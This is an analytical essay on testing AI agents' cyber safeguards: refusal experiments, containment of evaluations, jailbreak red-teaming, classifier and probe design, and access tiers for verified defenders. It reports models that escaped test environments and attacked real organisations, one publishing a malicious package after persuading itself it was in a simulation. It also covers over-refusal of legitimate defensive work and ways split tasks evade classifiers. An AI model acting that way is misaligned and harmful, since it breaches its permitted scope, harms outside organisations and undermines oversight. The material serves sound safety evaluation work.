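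Suspicion can also distort the comparison between arms. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 10% of runs with a neutral file and 30% of runs with a stored claim, because the claim sounds contrived. If suspicion itself caused a 27-point rise in refusals, it would raise the stored-claim arm's refusal rate by about 5 points relative to the neutral arm and hide half of a true 10-point fall. The tester should therefore report suspicion for each arm and keep the suspicious runs, because deleting them could remove more of the openly harmful tasks from one arm than from another.

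To estimate how much the agent's behavior differs between tests and real use, the tester can run part of the study in two settings. One would look like a typical benchmark, and the other would have a realistic project history, ordinary unfinished work and no mention of scoring. Neither is real use, so the result would probably understate the full difference. Still, a large difference between the two settings would be a good reason not to apply the main result to customers.

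### When compliance would be reasonable

Some practice systems are so artificial that an agent could reasonably conclude that an attack would harm nobody. If the prompt describes a simulation and the target holds only obvious dummy data, helping may be the correct response. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests that ask a model to imagine a situation or play a character, because bad behaviour might only show that the model followed an implied instruction to play along. The paper recommends realistic environments in which the model learns the important facts from files, tools and logs.

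Testers can check their tasks by showing security professionals exactly what the agent would see and asking whether they would proceed. If most would, the task belongs in the permitted set or needs more realistic evidence of harm. Testers can also add runs in which the system is clearly identified as a training range and the policy permits the work. An agent that refuses as often in these runs as on an apparently real network isn't distinguishing between the two.

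An artificial setting can also lead to real harm if the tester is wrong about what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. It broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly while believing that they were part of the exercise.

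### Containing the tests

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. In four of the six, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose real web domain shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model recognised in all four that the system was real, but that didn't make it stop.

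In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. The model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal.

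A sentence in the prompt therefore can't replace isolation. Before each set of runs, the tester should try to reach the internet from every machine in the environment, including those a partner operates, and confirm that every attempt fails. The agent's model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the harness needs one narrow connection to it. Fictional targets should use domain endings reserved for testing, which can't lead to a real company.

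The environment shouldn't contain any credentials that work elsewhere. Dhuri limited each container's network to the provider's service and a local practice service, but accidentally left keys for four providers where the agents could read them. One run printed all four keys. None of the agents used another provider's key, but a study of attacks shouldn't rely on that. Harmless substitutes can also limit the damage. For example, the test can count changing a marked file as a success instead of letting the agent build a program that would damage a real computer.

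Isolation can fail even without a configuration error. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Claude used a connection somebody had left open. The tester should therefore watch network traffic while the agent works and stop the run automatically if anything tries to leave the environment. Anthropic says real-time monitoring and more thorough reviews of transcripts or network logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The earliest incident dated to April, and the two affected organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the activity.

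Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A scope statement is worth including, but it might make refusals more or less likely, so every arm should have the same one.

### Disclosing incidents and results

Before the first run, the tester should write an incident plan that names the people who can stop the test and contact outsiders. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations but promised a redacted one. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, an independent AI evaluation group.

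A tester who finds weak refusals should privately send the provider the exact text and full logs needed to reproduce the problem, and allow time for a fix. The public report can give the class and location of the stored text, the results for every arm, the number of independent tasks, the grading rules and the model versions. The tester should publish the results even if the stored claim has no effect, because reporting only successful attacks would exaggerate how often persistent instructions work.

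## Testing the deployed safeguards as well as the model

The protocol for persistent instructions tests only the model in its harness. When customers use Claude Code or Codex, classifiers, access rules and account monitoring can stop an attack that the model has agreed to help with. Providers therefore test both with and without these safeguards.

### What each test can show

A test run with the safeguards off measures the model's refusal training. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations this way to check that the model's own behaviour meets the company's standard. The result also helps predict what happens when a safeguard fails, or when the provider lifts one for an approved customer.

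A test run with the safeguards on measures what a user could get from the product on the test date with the type of account used. It doesn't show whether the model would have refused without them, and its results go out of date whenever the provider adjusts a classifier.

The two results can be far apart. In an early experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MediaPost reports, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with classifiers added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model would have accepted. In general,

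share of attacks that get through = share the model accepts × share of those that the safeguards miss.

The last term has to be measured on attacks that the model accepted, because these may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognise. Suppose a model accepts 11% of attacks and the classifiers miss 2% of all attacks. If the failures are unrelated, 0.22% of attacks get past both. If wording that gets past the model often gets past the classifiers too, they might miss 15% of the attacks that the model accepts, and 1.65% would get past both. Separate scores for the model and the classifiers can't distinguish these cases, so the provider has to run the same attacks with the safeguards off and on.

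### An automated attacker with 400 calls

Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Opus 5 work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks because such tasks can enable widespread abuse.

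To test these safeguards, Anthropic uses another language model as the attacker. This model has no safeguards and is instructed to act like a human red-teamer seeking help with cyberattacks. It can call the protected Opus 5 up to 400 times. It can see when the safeguards block a call, and it can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else.

Each task runs in an isolated practice environment and has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files or moving data out of a network. A program then checks whether the attacker reached the goal.

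Anthropic describes the attack success rate as "very low" and similar to Fable 5's. It plots the rate in a chart, but the text doesn't give the figure or the number of tasks. The number of tasks matters even if every attack failed. After 20 failures on 20 independent tasks, the true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper limit). After 200 failures on 200 tasks, that limit would be 1.5%.

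Four hundred calls is a serious effort, but a determined person might make more. The attacker in the Mexican breach sent 1,088 prompts. But a real attacker might lose the account after dozens of blocks, and Anthropic doesn't mention bans in this test. It also doesn't mention running the attacking model alone, which would be a useful baseline because a capable model might complete some tasks without help from Opus 5.

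The description also doesn't mention Claude Code, a hostile instruction file or saved memory. A false claim of permission in CLAUDE.md could mislead the classifier as well as the model, since a language model makes the final decision in both cases. Testers could check this by rerunning the typed-claim and stored-claim arms with the safeguards on and recording whether the model or a classifier stopped each run.

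### What outside testers found

Anthropic also hired three outside teams to attack Opus 5's safeguards, using the example tasks from its earlier tests of Fable 5.

| Tester | Effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Roughly 100 hours | One |
| 10a Labs | Around 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | None |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker with 150 attempts per task | None |

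Trajectory Labs succeeded with prompts tailored to the one task, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to transfer readily to other tasks. The team found no new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different requests with little change.

These efforts can rule out very easy attacks by similar testers, but not attacks that rarely succeed. If 150 independent attempts at a task all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 2%. If the real chance were 0.1%, Gray Swan's attacker would fail all 150 times in 86% of such tests, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

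Hours of testing are harder to interpret because how much they reveal depends on who does the testing. If successes occur at random, one success in 100 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 18 hours to one in about 4,000. At a rate of one per 100 hours, a team working for 16 hours would find nothing 85% of the time, so the result from 10a Labs adds little to the one from Trajectory Labs.

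The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including requests in multi-step agent scenarios. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. A provider can't assume that a fix works until somebody has tested it in the configuration that customers will use.

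For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Forkast reports that the UK institute still found some that allowed long agentic work on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Even a search with that much computing time may not try the approach that a different attacker would use.

OpenAI's automated searches on Astra also found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it added protections against them and continues to test those protections against adapted attacks. The automated attackers had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't see. If a search with that access finds no jailbreak, it is stronger evidence that the safeguards hold than a failed search by an attacker who sees only the replies.

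Fable 5 had a similar history. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* notes that an external bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers later found a way around the safeguards, which led to US export controls and a temporary suspension of the model. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method. The method may have been narrower than a universal jailbreak, so it doesn't contradict the bounty's result, but it does mean that a long search for one kind of failure can miss another serious one.

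### Which requests the classifiers should block

A safeguard test needs a policy that says which blocks are correct. When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic published four categories of cyber use:

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
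| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis | Allow |

The classifier blocks some low-risk work because it allows only requests that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The margin also stops more high-risk requests, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

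Testers should report a block rate for each tier, because an average would hide the trade-off. Under this policy, blocking a request to patch a known flaw is a mistake, but blocking a scan of a public system may be an intended result of the margin, even though Anthropic doesn't consider such scans very dangerous.

The tiers also make the Claude Code refusal test harder to interpret. Its permitted prompts include requests to test websites for vulnerabilities, and Opus 5 completed almost every permitted run with the safeguards off. But for ordinary accounts, the Opus 5 classifiers cover high-risk dual use, including penetration testing. They could therefore block a customer from doing some work that counts as a success in the test. Readers can judge how useful a product is for security work only if the provider publishes completion rates with the safeguards on.

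### Source code and compiled programs

Opus 5's safeguards resemble Fable 5's, with one main exception. They let anyone ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, though the classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries. Anthropic argues that people with the source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the binary.

The distinction between source code and binaries is a reasonable but rough guide to whether a user is an attacker or a defender. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and a company may need to check a binary from a supplier that won't share the source. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

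Opus 5's skills partly support the change. On a test using open-source projects, it found a flaw in 79.4% of targets, almost as many as Mythos 5 (80%), but it built a complete exploit for only four targets, while Mythos 5 did so for 13. But an attacker could still take a flaw that Opus 5 found and develop the exploit with another model. Opus 5 also produced a working exploit in 52.4% of trials in a test on known Firefox flaws without the browser's full defences, up from 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

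Anthropic reports that Opus 5 blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5, but only slightly less binary analysis. It sampled vulnerability-finding traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade the samples. This method may overstate how much harmful traffic the safeguards catch, because the sample wouldn't include sessions that the probes missed. A fairer estimate would add harmful sessions from a source that doesn't depend on the probes, such as red-teaming runs in which a program confirmed the attack.

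### The cost of wrongful blocks

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. A wrongful block can leave a vulnerability open longer or interrupt the response to an attack. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected Astra's launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends. It warned that they could even stop long-running agent tasks or work that doesn't appear directly related to security.

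Wrongful blocks add up over a long session, just as an agent's lapses do. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, a session with 156 steps has about a 14% chance of at least one wrongful block. Providers should therefore measure how many defensive jobs the safeguards interrupt, as well as how many individual requests they block.

Blocks may also shift the balance towards attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on approved defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed. How strong this complaint is depends on how capable those open models are. If they can already do a task, blocking it in a commercial product mostly inconveniences honest users.

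### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A success rate treats a jailbreak that produces a simple script the same as one that produces a new attack on widely used software. Anthropic's draft framework, released with the four tiers, instead rates each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes the attacker further beyond existing tools |
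| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of targets and attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and skill to use it |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The combined score gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0. Anthropic can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is available soon, but can't lower it.

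Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same output would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects it.

The one success by Trajectory Labs would probably score low on breadth, since it depended on the task. A stored instruction that got around the safeguards in any project would score higher on breadth and ease of weaponisation, because an attacker could reuse it by copying one file. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Opus 5, but there could still be many less severe ones, so testers should publish how many they found at each severity level.

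The framework rates techniques for getting around safeguards, but an attacker who splits a job into smaller tasks may not need such techniques. Testers should therefore report the harm from completed split tasks separately, because a low jailbreak rating could otherwise conceal it.

### Access for verified defenders

Providers have also begun to verify users outside the conversation. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's programme in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. By April, OpenAI was putting less weight on limiting what models do and more on checking who gets access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

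In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and validating patches. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including security testing with specially trained cyber models.

Astra's full cyber abilities initially went to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, Fortune (2026) reported. Access had changed again by 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's help page listed these rules:

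| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

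The access tier can change a result substantially. In OpenAI's September tests, the Daybreak Blue tier raised the share of cyber red-teaming tasks that Astra completed from 7.4% to 76.9%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a November test of remote exploits, Astra with Blue refused every task, while the new GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. These figures show that "Astra with Daybreak Blue" doesn't describe one level of protection, though they don't show that Blue became stricter, because the tasks differed.

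An approved account still has the standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak and the request uses it. The switch in the Codex app is off by default. A tester who forgets to turn it on could mistake standard blocks for the approved tier's behaviour, so the log should record the account's approval and the switch setting for every run.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program follows a similar principle. It can remove blocks on bug bounty work and vulnerability research for approved defenders, and businesses can also apply for permission to do penetration testing. OpenAI likewise limits Red to organisations, with some exceptions, so independent researchers have fewer options for advanced offensive work.

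### Whether strong safeguards can make up for weak refusals

A provider can reasonably let a model help freely with dual-use work and rely on safeguards to stop abuse. It can change a classifier without retraining the model, and can set different rules for a student, a hospital's security team and a suspicious account. OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that safeguards apply along the whole chain.

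If an attack needs five steps and the safeguards independently miss each one 20% of the time, an attacker who gets one try at each step completes all five only about 0.03% of the time. The attacker's chance is higher if retries are possible or if one jailbreak works at every step. The universal jailbreaks that the UK institute found are the main evidence against assuming independence.

Safeguards and refusals can also share weaknesses. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this risk. Anthropic's probe reads the activity of the model it protects, so a cover story that causes the model to treat a harmful request as benign could also weaken the probe's signal. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal of harmfulness in several open models was weaker when the models had tools. Anthropic's probe may not have this problem, especially since its training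 included long agentic tasks, but testers should compare the probe's detection rate in chat with its rate in an agent.

Harmful tasks split across conversations are harder to detect for a classifier that reads one conversation at a time. OpenAI's threat model includes harmful work divided between sessions, accounts and products. The company has given its monitoring more context for high-risk users, but a careful attacker will try not to look high-risk. Anthropic's published safeguard tests for Opus 5 give no separate result for jobs split across sessions. A tester could measure how well safeguards detect split jobs by dividing known harmful jobs between several test accounts and recording how much of each job is complete before the provider links the accounts.

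Identity checks fail if someone else uses a verified account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved IP addresses, which makes a stolen key less useful. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls a computer inside the approved organisation.

A stolen account is particularly valuable if the provider has removed safeguards from it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that Blue customers used GPT-5.6 Sol in August without its system-level cyber guardrails, though the model could still refuse some requests. OpenAI says its access programmes keep monitoring in place and don't permit the highest-risk assistance. But a thief would face fewer real-time blocks, so the model's own refusals would matter more than on an ordinary account.

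Providers could test their deployed safeguards by giving a red team control of an approved test account whose usual user has a normal work history. The test would mainly measure how much harmful work the team finished and how long the provider took to notice. The provider's monitoring staff shouldn't know which account is involved.

Strong safeguards make weak refusals more tolerable on ordinary accounts, especially for dual-use requests, where a stricter model would turn away many honest users. They are a poor substitute for a model that refuses to help with ransomware and other attacks that no access tier permits. Training the model to refuse those requests reliably barely limits approved defenders, and it still protects against misuse if someone steals a defender's account.
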